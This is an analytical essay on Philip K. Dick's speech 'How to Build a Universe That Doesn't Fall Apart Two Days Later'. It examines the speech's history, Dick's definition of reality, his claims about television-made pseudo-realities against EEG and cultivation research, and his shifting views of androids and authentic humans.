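# Philip K. Dick's essay "How to Build a Universe That Doesn't Fall Apart Two Days Later"

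## The text, its history and its question about reality

*How to Build a Universe That Doesn't Fall Apart Two Days Later* (1978) is an essay, in the form of a speech, by the American science fiction writer Philip K. Dick. In it, he asks what reality is and what makes a human being authentic. He also charges that the media, governments, corporations, and religious and political groups of his day manufacture false realities and use electronic equipment to put them into people's heads. He calls these "pseudo-realities" or "spurious realities" and believes they turn the people who absorb them into fakes.

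Dick (1928–1982) published 44 novels and 121 short stories, by the count of the Santa Fe Institute. Critics outside science fiction mostly ignored him while he lived, although *The Man in the High Castle* won the Hugo Award, the highest honour in the genre, in 1963. His wider fame came after his death, helped by films such as *Blade Runner*, which Hollywood adapted from his novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*

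### A speech with no known audience

Dick wrote the text as a speech. He brings his listeners "official greetings from Disneyland", notes that none of them are wearing Mickey Mouse hats, and mentions a headline he saw in a California newspaper "just before I flew here". So people describe it as a speech he gave. The online archive Aphelis lists it as a 1978 speech. The small press isolarii's blurb for the latest edition describes Dick lecturing "against the surreal backdrop of Disneyland", and FAD Magazine, in its notice of the same edition, calls it understandable to assume that he spoke at the park.

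Lawrence Sutin, Dick's biographer, thinks otherwise. In a headnote to *The Shifting Realities of Philip K. Dick* (1995), his edited collection of Dick's nonfiction, he writes that the piece "was written as a speech but was likely never delivered". He gives no reasons, but in the same headnote he gives a place and month for two other speeches, Vancouver in February 1972 and Metz in September 1977, while none of the accounts that date this one to 1978 includes a host or a day. Dick evidently had in mind an audience away from home, perhaps at a university, since he jokes about the colleges that have begun to invite science fiction writers, but the line about flying doesn't show that he ever spoke to such an audience. It does count against Disneyland as the venue, because he lived a few miles from the park, in Santa Ana, and would not have flown there.

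One fan bibliography's page on *I Hope I Shall Arrive Soon*, the book in which the essay first appeared, also wrongly places the speech at a science fiction convention in Metz, France, in 1976. Dick spoke at Metz a year later, from a different text. According to *Philip K. Dick, a landmark conference*, a notice from the French national research centre (CNRS), he was guest of honour at the city's second international science fiction festival and lectured there on 24 September 1977. Sutin gives the title of that lecture as "If You Find This World Bad, You Should See Some of the Others". "How to Build a Universe" must be a different speech, since Dick says in it that the year is 1978.

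The essay was first published in 1985, three years after Dick's death, in Doubleday's *I Hope I Shall Arrive Soon*, a collection of ten stories and this essay. Gollancz published a British edition in 1986. Sutin reprinted the text in 1995 alongside Dick's speeches about androids, and in November 2024 isolarii published it alone as a palm-sized, 120-page book. David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, wrote the introduction. Its title, "Fascism in a Teacup", refers to the anecdote that opens the essay. A producer from Paris television once had Dick and the novelist Norman Spinrad discuss the rise of fascism while riding in a spinning teacup at Disneyland.

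### Two questions, a dog and a punched tape

Dick moves by association, and any summary makes him sound tidier than he is. After the jokes, he names the two questions he has written about for twenty-seven years, "What is reality?" and "What constitutes the authentic human being?" He defines reality in one sentence, accuses the makers of pseudo-realities, and claims that fake realities create fake humans, by which he means living people. In the long middle of the essay he writes about himself, describing coincidences between one of his novels and the Bible, and a vision he had in 1974. He then discusses early Greek philosophy. He returns to the authentic human only near the end, and describes such a person as someone who refuses to do what he knows he should not.

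The title comes from Dick's remark that novelists, like television producers, build universes, and that his editors hope his will last longer than two days. He confides that he prefers the ones that fall apart, because he likes to see how the characters cope.

Dick traces the question about reality to his first story, sold in 1951, about a dog who thinks that the garbagemen steal the good food his family stores in a metal can. The dog is wrong, but Dick calls his reasoning "in a sense logical" given the facts he has. From there Dick began to wonder whether every person lives in a private world, whether some of these worlds are truer than others, and whether a schizophrenic's might be as real as anyone's. In a later story, a man named Garson Poole learns in hospital that he is an android and that everything he experiences comes from a punched tape in his chest. He punches a new hole in the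 tape, and a flock of ducks flies through the room. When he cuts the tape, the world disappears for the other characters as well, which Dick admits makes no sense unless they too were on the tape.

The dog is mistaken about a world that exists, with a can and some garbage in it, whereas there may be nothing at all behind what Poole perceives. When Dick asks what is real, he never says which of these cases he has in mind, and the essay shifts between them.

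In 1972, a student in Canada asked Dick to define reality in one sentence for a philosophy paper. He told her, "Reality is that which, when you stop believing in it, doesn't go away." In the essay, he says he has not managed anything more lucid since. Dick had already written in a 1965 essay on schizophrenia, reprinted in Sutin's collection, that we call something reality because of one attribute: "It can't be escaped."

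### From Parmenides to A.D. 50

Dick first tries the question out on two pre-Socratic Greek philosophers, Parmenides, who taught that only what never changes is real, and Heraclitus, who taught that everything changes. He concludes, validly, that if both are right, nothing is real. He then jokes that Parmenides grew old and died, so by his own standard he never existed. But if Heraclitus was right, Parmenides did exist, and so perhaps Parmenides was right after all. That last step fails, since a man can exist and be mistaken, and Dick hardly pretends otherwise. He wants to show that anyone who asks what is ultimately real soon starts talking nonsense. He credits David Hume with a story about sceptics who met to proclaim their scepticism and then left by the door rather than the window. The drop outside the window is a decent illustration of the definition of reality Dick gave the student,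 since it would still be there if the sceptics stopped believing in it.

The rest of the essay is Dick's testimony about events in his own life. In 1970 he wrote the novel *Flow My Tears, the Policeman Said*, which Doubleday published in February 1974. Near its end a police general, Felix Buckman, weeping for his dead sister, meets a black stranger at an all-night gas station and finds some comfort in talking to him. When Dick described the scene to his priest, the priest recognised it from the Book of Acts, the New Testament's account of the first Christians, in which a disciple called Philip meets a black man on the road and baptises him. Dick says he had never read Acts. When he read it, he found that the Roman official who interrogates Saint Paul is called Felix. The novel's hero is called Jason, so Dick looked up the name in an index to the Bible and found a Jason in Acts. Four years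 later, two months before he wrote the speech, he helped a stranded motorist fill a can at an all-night gas station, noticed that the man was black, and felt that he had lived out his own scene.

The parallels are weaker than Dick makes them. Jason in the novel is a fugitive who hides in someone's house, while Jason in Acts is the householder who shelters a fugitive. Dick counts this "exact inversion" as a match too, and attributes it to a mysterious Spirit having a laugh. Someone who accepts both similarities and reversals, and looks for them with an index after the book is finished, can connect a great many books to the Bible. Dick also wrongly claims that a Jason appears "once and only once" in the Bible. A Jason also sends greetings at the end of Paul's letter to the Romans. People in a largely Christian country pick up Bible stories without reading them, which would explain the parallels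 in the novel, and Dick himself writes that the material "snared my unconscious and crept into my novel". The encounter with the motorist may have been chance.

Dick had the vision a week after the novel was published, on the day an oral surgeon removed two of his wisdom teeth under sodium pentothal, an anaesthetic. Later that day, bleeding and in pain, he opened the door to a young woman from the pharmacy who wore a gold necklace with a fish on it. He asked what the fish meant, and she told him that early Christians had worn the sign. He writes that he then experienced *anamnesis*, a Greek word that he translates as "loss of forgetfulness". He remembered that he and the girl were secret Christians hiding from the Romans, and that Jesus had only just left them and would soon return. For a short time he saw the outlines of Rome.

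More visions followed. Erik Davis, in *Philip K. Dick's Divine Interference* (Techgnosis, 1996), mentions a pink beam of information, a female voice from outer space and telepathic contact with a first-century Christian named Thomas. Dick wrote some two million words about possible explanations in a private journal, the *Exegesis*, but never settled on one. Davis reports that Sutin considered temporal lobe epilepsy the most likely physical cause. Davis does not think epilepsy would make the episode any less Dick's own, because novels Dick had written years earlier contain false worlds that collapse when a message arrives from outside.

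Dick's essay offers a theory that he calls the only answer he has. He proposes that time as people experience it is not real, and that beneath the changing world lies a permanent one, the world of the Book of Acts, at about A.D. 50. He wonders whether 1978 could be a counterfeit laid over it, drawing on a medieval idea of Satan as the "Ape of God", who replaces creation with imitations. He then pictures himself telling a psychiatrist that he lives in Judaea under the Procurator Felix, while the psychiatrist signals to two large orderlies. Dick says he knows that Jimmy Carter is President and how to get from his apartment to Disneyland. He adds that Disneyland disproves the theory, because the park exists and Saint Paul would never have gone near it.

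The joke raises a real objection to Dick's theory that the true date is about A.D. 50. Disneyland is still there whatever he believes about Judaea, whereas he saw Rome only briefly. By his 1972 definition of reality, then, 1978 has a better claim to be real than A.D. 50. He keeps the theory anyway, in a softer form: the ancient world remains hidden under the modern one, and a Spirit reveals it to people if it wishes. No observation of the modern world could count against that version. It is also hard to reconcile with an earlier page, where he confesses "a secret love of chaos" and warns his audience not to assume that order and stability are always good. By the middle of the essay he has sided with the philosopher who held that reality never changes, and he says cheerfully that "Parmenides would be proud of me."

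The later pages on the Greeks give the theory some support. Dick takes from the Greeks the view that the universe is fundamentally a single mind, and concludes that if God thinks about Rome in A.D. 50, that Rome exists. Krakauer, as quoted by the Santa Fe Institute, calls the essay "a manifesto in subjective idealism", the doctrine that things exist only in minds. That description fits these pages, but the doctrine seems to be the reverse of the 1972 definition, which makes reality the part of the world that does not need anyone's belief. The two are compatible only if the mind in question is God's, since a world in God's thoughts would exist whatever any person believed. Krakauer also calls the essay a Menippean satire, an old form that mocks ideas and attitudes more than individuals, which is a reason not to read any one page too strictly as Dick's position.

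### Fake fakes

Dick imagines people sneaking into Disneyland one night and replacing its mechanical birds, which caw and shriek as visitors pass, with live ones. The officials would be horrified to discover "the cruel hoax". Dick calls a real thing that replaces an imitation a "fake fake". He then imagines real hippos and lions, and the park's Matterhorn turning into a genuine snow-covered mountain, at which point Disneyland would have to close.

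The live bird fools visitors even though it is real, because they take it for a machine. The mechanical bird fools hardly anyone. Dick grants elsewhere in the essay that visitors know about the motors and that "no deception is taking place". Whether something deceives therefore depends partly on what its audience expects.

Dick then gives the idea a religious turn. He suggests that the universe may have begun as a kind of illusion, and that God may be slowly and secretly making it real. He recognises this as a Gnostic idea, from an ancient religious movement whose followers thought the visible world false or inferior. The universe would then be like the park, with everyone living inside it while the birds change. This is a hope, and he has no argument for it. Shortly before the end he concedes, of his two questions, "I have not been able to answer the first". He has an intuition that the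 world of the Bible is real but veiled, which he says is based on "a mixture of mystical experience, reasoning, and faith". In the closing line he returns to the birds, saying that when time ends, the animals at Disneyland will stop being simulations "and, for the first time, a real bird will sing."

### Testing the definition

The philosopher David Chalmers, whose book *Reality+* (2022) defends the view that virtual worlds are real, has used the definition of reality that Dick gave the student. Chalmers's *Précis of Reality+* explains that the book's sixth chapter separates different notions of reality, and he goes through five of them in an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality+*. A thing can be real in that it exists, has effects, does not wholly depend on our minds, is genuine, or is roughly as it seems. He quotes Dick's definition as a slogan for the third,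 independence from minds.

The slogan is narrower than the notion of mind-independence. Chalmers gives a mirage of water up ahead as one example of a mind-dependent thing. A driver who knows about mirages has stopped believing in the water but still sees it until the road bends, so what she sees persists without her belief even though it isn't real water.

Another difficulty is that Dick's 1972 definition of reality doesn't distinguish fakes from genuine things, although he spent much of his career writing about fakes. In Chalmers's example, a robot kitten is a real object, but most people would deny that it is a real kitten. The same is true of the mechanical birds at Disneyland. They stay on their perches whether or not anyone believes in them, so they meet Dick's definition as easily as live birds do.

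Chalmers says money makes the third notion controversial, since something is money partly because people treat it as money. Suppose a woman wakes up one morning convinced that money is a fiction. The twenty-dollar bill in her purse still buys groceries, because the grocer believes in it, and he believes in it because his suppliers do. Her landlord still wants the rent, and if she stops paying, police officers will eventually evict her. Their power over her doesn't depend on her opinion either. It depends on the other officers, the judge and the neighbours, who all take it for granted that the police may do this. She can't remove the power of money or the police by ceasing to believe in it herself. If everyone stopped believing on the same morning, the bill would be just printed paper, and the officer would still have a gun but no authority.

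Dick's test for reality gives different results depending on whether "you" in his sentence means one person or everybody. If it means one person, money counts as real, which seems right, but so does the apparatus that people build on a lie. If a government falsely announces that a certain town is full of spies and one resident doesn't believe it, the roadblocks, the searches and the neighbours' suspicion all remain. That resident would find roadblocks whether or not there were spies, and so can't learn from them whether the spies exist. If "you" means everybody, the roadblocks come down and the lie has no further effect, but money and the law disappear too, and no single person can run the test.

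Chalmers takes an opposite slogan from the *Harry Potter* novels. Harry objects that what he is seeing is only happening inside his head, and the headmaster Dumbledore asks why that should make it any less real. This standard counts too many things as real to be much use against propaganda, but it does allow for things that exist because people keep thinking about them.

Dick had earlier come closer to an answer. In a 1964 essay on hallucination, also in Sutin's collection, he argued that language links people's private worldviews until they form a common reality, and that the subjective thus "becomes objective -- agreed on". On that account, some of what a person faces persists because other people believe in it. The 1972 definition leaves those other people out. It works well for private fantasies, which disappear when the one person who believes in them stops. But the pseudo-realities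 Dick attacks in the next paragraph of "How to Build a Universe" have audiences of millions, and they do not go away when one viewer stops believing in them.

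## How manufactured realities are said to produce fake humans

Dick turns from philosophy to politics in one sentence, charging that the media, governments, corporations, and religious and political groups manufacture pseudo-realities. He says electronic hardware delivers them "right into the heads of the reader, the viewer, the listener". Dick spreads his account of how they supposedly turn living people into fakes over several pages, among jokes and discussions of Greek philosophers.

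Dick thinks pseudo-realities work on an audience through words and pictures. Whoever controls the meaning of words controls "the people who must use the words". He credits this point to George Orwell's *1984*, in which the rulers design a language that cannot express disloyal thoughts. Pictures control what people perceive, and he argues that "Comprehension follows perception", so people who see the world as you do will think as you do. Because television synchronises words with pictures, he believes it can make total control of viewers possible, especially young ones.

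Dick claims that viewers also help create the false reality. After a few hours of television, he says, they don't know what they have seen. Their memories have blanks, like memories of dreams, and they later fill these with things that are false. He concludes that "We have colluded in our own doom", but "colluded" is a strange verb to use, since he has just said that viewers take part unknowingly.

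Finally, people whose outlook has come from pseudo-realities make new ones and sell them to others, who become "forgeries of themselves". Dick calls the result "just a very large version of Disneyland". He writes that fake realities create fake humans, "or" that fake humans generate fake realities. Such a loop could explain why pseudo-realities persist, but he never explains how the first one started.

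The claim about words is the least supported part of the argument. Orwell's state can redefine a word because it has no competitors, but Dick's manufacturers of reality include churches, companies, parties and governments that contradict one another daily. They would have to agree on a word's meaning before any of them could use it to control people. Dick gives no example of a word whose meaning anyone has taken control of, and he soon moves on to television.

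### The police always win

Dick's main example is the television police drama. He watches his eleven-year-old daughter watching television and wonders what she is learning. In the cop shows, cars swerve, crash and catch fire, and the police are always good and always win. He thinks viewers learn from this that they should not fight authority, because they will lose. They also learn to give information to Officer Baretta, the undercover detective in an ABC series that ran from 1975 to 1978, if he asks for it, because he is a good man who loves them and they should love him.

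A television series can give a child a false picture of the police even if no single episode contains a falsehood, since honest detectives do catch robbers. The picture becomes false over a hundred episodes in which the detective is always honest and always catches the robber, and a child who has never dealt with the police has little to compare it with. This can happen without anybody at the network wanting obedient citizens, because the hero of a weekly series has to win so that he can return the next week.

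But the same passage contains a problem for the claim that comprehension follows perception. Dick worries about what he calls "miscuing", when a small child watches a programme made for adults and misunderstands half or maybe all of it. The child and the adult have seen the same pictures but come away with different ideas. Television may well mislead a child this way, but then the producers aren't controlling what the child thinks.

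Dick treats *Baretta* as a pseudo-reality but exempts science fiction, because readers know in advance not to believe it, and Disneyland, because visitors understand that motors drive the pirates. Viewers of *Baretta* also know that they are watching an actor, and Dick doesn't explain why the show is different. The best answer on his behalf is that viewers disbelieve the plot but may still absorb background assumptions, such as the idea that detectives usually solve robberies. Few visitors form beliefs about modern piracy from the pirate ride. If that is the difference, calling a work fiction doesn't make it harmless, and Dick's own novels lose their exemption.

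### Makers who do not know what is true

Dick writes of the people who manufacture pseudo-realities, "I do not distrust their motives; I distrust their power." He says producers, scriptwriters and directors don't know how much of their content is true, and so are "victims of their own product, along with us". This is almost the reverse of what critics of propaganda usually assume, which is that the liar knows the truth and hides it. Dick includes himself among these producers and writers, because he creates universes for a living and admits he can't tell which parts of his writing are true, if any are.

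This makes the theory more plausible, because it needs no conspiracy. It also makes it harder to say what anyone should stop doing.

Dick doesn't consistently treat the makers of false realities as innocent. In the middle of the essay he says that the blur between fiction and truth is "in all probability" not deliberate, but near the end he calls the spurious realities "deliberately manufactured fakes" and complains of hucksters and the fraudulent. Both statements can be true of a police drama, whose makers deliberately invent a story without intending to give a false impression of the police, but not of a government that announces a victory it knows to be a defeat, or of a seller who knows the product doesn't work. Dick puts governments and corporations at the head of his list next to the media, but his idea that the makers are innocent comes from his experience as a novelist and fits entertainment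 much better than lying.

The same theory supports Dick's argument against labels. He says the law can't make an author label his work the way a can of pudding lists its ingredients, because you can't compel him to declare which parts are true if he doesn't know himself. He is right that a law can't make people disclose what nobody knows, though it can make them disclose what they do know or try to find out what they don't.

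Dick's objection to labelling has limited force, though. The producer of a police drama may not know whether it portrays the police accurately, but he knows that actors are playing the parts, who paid for the programme, and whether a police department vetted the script. A law could require him to state any of these facts. It could also require him to check some others, such as how many robberies the police actually solve, which anyone can look up. The objection also doesn't apply to labels saying how a piece of media was made, which now matter for AI-generated content, because its maker knows this.

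Dick supports the claim that authors don't know what is true with another story about *Flow My Tears, the Policeman Said*. In the novel, a nineteen-year-old named Kathy seems to work for the criminal underground but really works for the police, and she has a relationship with a police inspector. On Christmas Day 1970, after finishing the book, Dick met a nineteen-year-old Kathy who turned out to be a drug dealer. One evening she stopped at the door of a restaurant and confessed to a relationship with the police inspector sitting inside. Dick says he had written something true without knowing it. But this was only a case of a real woman coming to resemble an invented one. An author doesn't need to foresee events to investigate whether a programme portrays the police accurately, because that depends on what police in general are like.

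### Television and the brain

As evidence of television's power, Dick cites EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They supposedly show that after about half an hour of viewing, the brain decides nothing is happening, enters a "hypnoidal twilight state" and emits alpha waves, because the eyes hardly move. Alpha waves, at roughly 8 to 13 cycles a second, are typically strong when a person is awake but relaxed.

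Dick gives no source for the research, which goes back to the American market researcher Herbert Krugman. In *The Impact of Television Advertising*, Krugman (1965) suggested that commercials can work on people who are barely involved in them, by shifting how they perceive a product without first changing their attitude to it. Around 1970 he looked for this low involvement in one person's brain waves, and he published the results in 1971. He concluded that the brain's basic response was to the medium, whatever the content, and that this response was active for print and passive for television.

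Dick may have picked this up from a popular book. Mander's *Four Arguments for the Elimination of Television* (1977) quotes Krugman and two Canberra psychologists, Merrelyn and Fred Emery, and its discussion closely resembles Dick's passage. In Mander's summary of the Emerys, the brain has "essentially decided that there is nothing of interest going on", the eyes are still, and the right half of the brain keeps receiving the images. Mander calls this "sleep teaching", which is close to Dick's "sleep-learning". Science News also ran a feature, *TV, Brain Waves and Human Behavior*, in April 1978, the year Dick wrote the speech, but there is no proof that he read either.

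Mander is fairly open about how little evidence there was, and the Emerys acknowledged that they didn't have much. Erik Peper, a brain-wave researcher, told Mander that he knew of only one experiment besides Krugman's, which had a single subject. In the other experiment, which Peper had worked on with Thomas Mulholland, ten children watched their favourite programmes. The researchers expected them to go in and out of alpha, but they stayed in it almost the whole time.

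Some of it has held up. Daugherty, Hoffman and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring consumer neural activation to differentiate cognitive processing of advertising*, repeated Krugman's work with modern methods and largely confirmed his pattern of brain waves across repeated showings of commercials. According to *Effects of context on the neural correlates of attention* (2021), alpha waves at the back of college students' heads were strongest in class while they watched a video, and were stronger during videos and lectures than during group or independent work. By this measure, people watching a screen do seem less engaged than people who are doing something, but so do people listening to a lecture.

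The idea that television puts viewers in a trance fits poorly with recordings of their brain activity. Researchers generally read a drop in alpha waves at the back of the head as a sign of visual attention, as *Individual EEG measures of attention, memory, and motivation* (2019) explains. When 26 people saw nine commercials inside a half-hour situation comedy, their alpha varied from one half-second to the next with the cuts and movement on the screen. Their brains would not keep responding to the cuts if they registered nothing happening. Viewers also remembered a commercial less well the more alpha they produced during it, which is hard to reconcile with a theory of sleep-learning. In their second experiment, Daugherty and colleagues could distinguish the commercials from one another by viewers' brain responses, so content matters as well as the medium.

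The link to hypnosis is weaker still. When Mander asked the hypnosis expert Freda Morris how to tell whether someone is hypnotised, she said that no physiological measurement exists. Perlini and Spanos (1991), in *EEG Alpha Methodologies and Hypnotizability*, reviewed the research and concluded that people's alpha waves have no systematic relation to how easily they can be hypnotised.

Even slow reactions are ambiguous evidence of a stupor, because a child absorbed in a story is also slow to respond. Mander had heard of a study in which children watching television reacted to an emergency far more slowly than children doing something else, and Peper took this as confirmation that television trains people not to react. But in *Preschool children's attention to television*, an experiment in which 35 five-year-olds had to respond to sounds during *Sesame Street*, the researchers treated a slow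 response as a sign that the programme was occupying the child's mind.

Dick also says that much of television's information goes to the right hemisphere of the brain and misses the left, "where the conscious personality is located". This exaggerates real discoveries about patients whose hemispheres surgeons had disconnected. In everyone else, the two hemispheres constantly exchange information. Most people also process language mainly in the left hemisphere, so they use it to follow the dialogue in a show like *Baretta*. The balance of activity between the hemispheres also seems to depend on what is showing. Several of the studies reviewed in *Individual EEG measures* found relatively more activity at the left front of the head, judged by a larger drop in alpha waves there, when people liked what they were watching.

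Dick refers only to "recent experiments" as evidence of subliminal reception, and Krugman is again a possible source. In *Memory without Recall, Exposure without Perception*, he argued that recall is a limited indicator of memory, and elsewhere he described television as transmitting huge amounts of information that viewers don't think about at the time. This is plausible, since most people can hum a jingle they never tried to learn. But a jingle is audible, whereas a subliminal message is too faint or brief for anyone to notice, so Krugman's point about inattention doesn't support the claim that viewers "only imagine" that they consciously see what is on the screen.

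The claim about filling in blanks has much better support. Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff (2019), in *Filling the gap despite full attention*, showed people short football clips and warned them that half the clips lacked the moment when a player touches the ball. Although the viewers were watching for that moment, they reported seeing the missing contact more often when the next shot followed from it, such as the ball in flight, than when it didn't. The researchers think people very quickly infer the kick from its result. *Understanding Moment-to-Moment Processing of Visual Narratives* describes an earlier experiment in which people talking through wordless picture stories mentioned a key event 59% of the time when its picture was missing and 42% of the time when it was there.

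So people do help to construct what they remember seeing, as Dick says, and *How does it end?* (2024) calls this kind of completion a form of false memory. But it happens to people who are paying full attention, so it doesn't require a twilight state. It is also usually harmless, since a ball in flight has normally been kicked, and film editors rely on audiences to work this out. Dick's argument depends on viewers filling gaps with a false view of society, and these experiments don't show that.

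### What television does to beliefs

A better test of Dick's theory was already under way when he wrote. George Gerbner, a communications researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to know whether people who watch a lot of television come to believe that the world resembles it, an effect he called "cultivation". His team first recorded what television drama contained. *Trends in Network Television Drama and Viewer Conceptions of Social Reality, 1967-1979* (Gerbner, Larry Gross and colleagues, 1980) drew on 1,674 programmes with 4,785 major characters. The researchers then asked people questions about the real world and compared the answers of heavy and light viewers. In work published in 1976, for example, Gerbner and Gross asked what share of working Americans had jobs in law enforcement. Police are common on television, and heavy viewers were more likely to choose the answer that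 was too high.

Gerbner's view of television was close to Dick's. His team's *Television Violence, Victimization, and Power* (1980) describes it as an institution that mainly maintains and reinforces conventional values, beliefs and behaviour. Gerbner was also interested in patterns across the whole schedule, which partly answers the objection that Dick's manufacturers disagree with one another. Competing networks can give the same impression of the police without planning to, if they all find that the same sort of story sells.

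The effect is real but small. In 2021 Erik Hermann, Michael Morgan and James Shanahan combined 3,842 results from 406 samples, going back to the 1970s, and found an average correlation of .107 between watching television and holding the beliefs it might be expected to cultivate. Differences in viewing account for about 1% of the differences in belief. If half the population holds a belief, a correlation of that size means that about 55 in 100 people in the heavier-viewing half hold it, compared with about 45 in 100 in the lighter-viewing half.

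The figure has stayed about the same for decades despite major changes in television, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of the 1970s. It may be somewhat high, because small samples gave larger effects, which can happen when small studies that find nothing go unpublished. Most of this research also can't show which way the influence runs, since someone who is afraid of crime may stay home in the evening and watch television.

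The effect does not seem limited to television. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023), in *Cultivation and social media*, found an average effect of .123 across 66 samples of social media users. The effect was smaller where researchers had measured active use, which slightly supports Dick's worry about passive audiences.

Surveys leave open whether entertainment media shape people's views of the police or the reverse, but an experiment can show whether media have an effect. For *Asymmetry in media effects on perceptions of police*, researchers asked people about the police before and after showing them a positive, negative or mixed clip from entertainment media. The clips could change people's views, but negative images of police had the most effect. This counts against the idea that a likeable detective wins viewers over to authority, though the experiment didn't test the effect of watching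 a show like *Baretta* for years.

### From a mistaken viewer to a fake human

Dick says that the bombardment of pseudo-realities produces "spurious humans" very quickly, and that they are "as fake as the data pressing at them from all sides". This goes far beyond the research, which finds that heavy television viewers are slightly more likely than light viewers to hold certain beliefs, some of them false. A person can hold many false beliefs without being a fake person, and Dick never says how many would make someone fake.

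Dick's defenders could reply that these studies understate the effect. They compare heavy viewers with light ones, but light viewers live among people who watch television and may absorb the same picture second-hand. If everyone has taken in the same pseudo-reality, comparing them will not reveal it. Gerbner made much the same point about his own results. The point is fair, but it shows only that the influence could be larger than the surveys can detect, not that it is. A pseudo-reality shared by everyone would also leave Dick without any genuine people to compare the fakes with.

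A more serious problem is that Dick treats the source of a belief as proof of whether the believer is genuine. Nearly everyone gets nearly all their beliefs, including the true ones, from other people. Two neighbours might both think the local police are honest, one because she has watched a lot of *Baretta* and the other because her sister is a sergeant. The first has a worse reason and may well be wrong, but that doesn't make her a fake human. If a detective asked her to inform on a family down the street who had done nothing wrong, she could still refuse, and we couldn't predict from her answers to a survey about crime whether she would.

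## The authentic human and the earlier android speeches

For Dick, a refusal like hers is the mark of a genuine human being. He had come close to this view in *The Android and The Human* (1972), a speech he gave at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver. Sutin dates the speech to February of that year, but a catalogue note by the bookseller Ken Lopez, who was selling the 42-page typescript, places it at a science fiction convention in March. Dick wrote that he had tried to sum up "an entire lifetime of developing thought". He returned to androids in a 1975 essay, and by 1978 he had reversed much of what he had said in Vancouver.

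### People as instruments

Dick says that psychologists have taught people to stop seeing life in rocks and trees, but that computers and self-regulating systems are now beginning to behave as if they were alive. He doesn't think these machines want anything, any more than a pistol wants to fire, but it bothers him that people may be no different. He borrows the philosopher Spinoza's example of a falling stone that, if it could think, would believe it wanted to fall. People may likewise be following "tropisms", automatic responses like a plant's turning towards the light, and mistaking them for choices. Dick imagines a man who shoots a robot and sees it weep and bleed. The dying robot shoots back, and smoke rises from the electric pump it had taken for the man's heart.

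Dick uses "android" for some living people as well as machines. A person becomes an android when he turns into an instrument of someone else's purpose, which Dick calls the greatest evil he can imagine, even if the purpose is good. He probably wouldn't apply the word to a bus driver, since he speaks of reducing people to "mere use" and the driver has a life after his shift. But Dick also says it makes no difference whether a person allows this to happen or is manipulated without his knowledge, because "the results are the same". He therefore disregards consent, the most obvious difference between a bus driver and a slave.

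"Androidization requires obedience", Dick goes on, and above all predictability, since a flashlight that lights up only now and then is useless. He therefore puts his hope in delinquent Californian teenagers, because they are unreliable. While a car radio broadcasts the official view of the Vietnam War, a boy disconnects the speaker to install a better one, without noticing that the voice was trying to tell him something. "Phone freaks" build devices that trick the telephone network into giving them free calls. One of them, Captain Crunch, took his name from a cereal-box whistle that sounds at 2,600 cycles a second, the tone the telephone company used to mark a line as idle.

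Dick prefers a boy who smuggles four friends into a drive-in cinema in the trunk of his car to protesters who sit down in front of troop trains. He thinks organised movements only ever pit one group using force against another. If the country becomes totalitarian, he advises the free individual to "cheat, lie, evade, fake it, be elsewhere, forge documents". His last example, of whom he says "God bless her", is a girl who parked behind a Coca-Cola truck and filled her car with cases of bottles. After she and her friends had drunk them all, she returned the empties to a shop for the deposit.

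Sutin thinks the speech's rape jokes, about a man and a sewing machine, have "aged very badly", and he doubts that praise for "random ripoffs" will convince people who live with a lot of crime. The Coca-Cola story also fails by Dick's own standard, because somebody, quite possibly the driver, had to account for the missing cases, and the girl had used him for her purposes without asking.

Sutin still finds the central distinction between android and human "a suggestive one", and Dick's story about a pigeon supports that modest praise. A factory trained the bird to inspect parts on an assembly line, giving it a grain of corn when it pecked a button to reject a bad one. It could work for eighteen hours without tiring, and it went on rejecting bad parts after the corn ran out. Dick says that he would have cheated and rejected a good part whenever he was hungry, whereas an android would starve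 first. He suspects that this inability to make an exception is the essence of the android mind. People in terrible trouble, by contrast, try one response after another as each fails, and he thinks some of them become human at that moment. One can usefully ask whether a soldier or a clerk is able to stop doing what others have set him to do.

### The spectator

*Man, Android and Machine* (1975) may never have been a speech. It first appeared in *Science Fiction at Large* (1976), a British anthology edited by Peter Nicholls, which a library catalogue describes as a series of lectures at the Institute of Contemporary Arts in London between January and March 1975. But Sutin, who says where Dick delivered the Vancouver and Metz speeches, mentions only the book for this piece. Whatever Dick may have planned for London, he wrote the published version for readers. He quotes, with page numbers, from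 a journal issue dated March 1975, and ends with a long letter he had sent to a psychologist.

In this essay an android is something that passes for human in order to deceive people cruelly, whatever its origin. Dick insists on "a difference of behavior", not of essence, between humans and androids. To him, a person who sees what happens to his fellow creatures and doesn't care is the same as an android whose builders left out feeling for others. A machine that interrupts its routine to help someone deserves to be called human, and no study of its wiring could show otherwise. The machine still has to disobey its programme, but now it does so for somebody's sake.

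A few paragraphs later Dick warns that a killer may wear a gentle mask and a gentle creature a frightening one, so we have to look into the heart of each. This is a problem for him if androids differ from humans only in behaviour, because an android that behaved kindly enough would then be human, and there would be nothing further to discover about its heart. He could reply that by behaviour he means everything someone does over many years, including when kindness requires sacrifice and nobody is watching. That would save the definition, but nobody could apply it to a stranger.

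### From theft to open refusal

In "How to Build a Universe", Dick defines the authentic human as someone who "instinctively knows what he should not do" and refuses to do it, even if this brings "dread consequences" on him and those he loves. Such people say no to a tyrant and calmly accept what follows. Their acts are usually small and go unrecorded. Dick finds their authenticity in these "quiet refusals" rather than in a willingness to perform great deeds.

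Dick had admired refusal in 1972 too, but the teenagers he described then refused out of what he called "pure selfishness" and avoided the consequences when they could. The boy with the car radio hadn't heard the government's case for the war, so he wasn't rejecting it. The authentic human of 1978 has a conscience and stays to face the judge, whereas Dick had earlier advised defendants to smear the judge as a drunk driver.

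The pigeon shows how much Dick's view had changed. In 1972 the android was the one who would die before breaking a rule, and six years later the hero is. The two views are compatible if the android follows the factory's rule and the hero follows his own. But Dick had to give up the idea that being predictable makes someone like an android. If a woman has never informed on her neighbours and never will, anyone who knows her can predict that she will refuse, and by the 1972 standard she would be halfway to being an android. He was right to drop that standard, because what matters is whether the police can make her talk, not whether her friends can predict that she won't.

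Dick doesn't explain why he stopped recommending lies and theft, though he could hardly tell people to forge documents while complaining about manufactured realities. Yet his new account has no obvious place for someone who hides a fugitive in the attic and tells the police that the house is empty. She knows she should not give the fugitive up, and she refuses by lying. The omission is strange because the secret Christians in his vision also hid their faith from the Romans.

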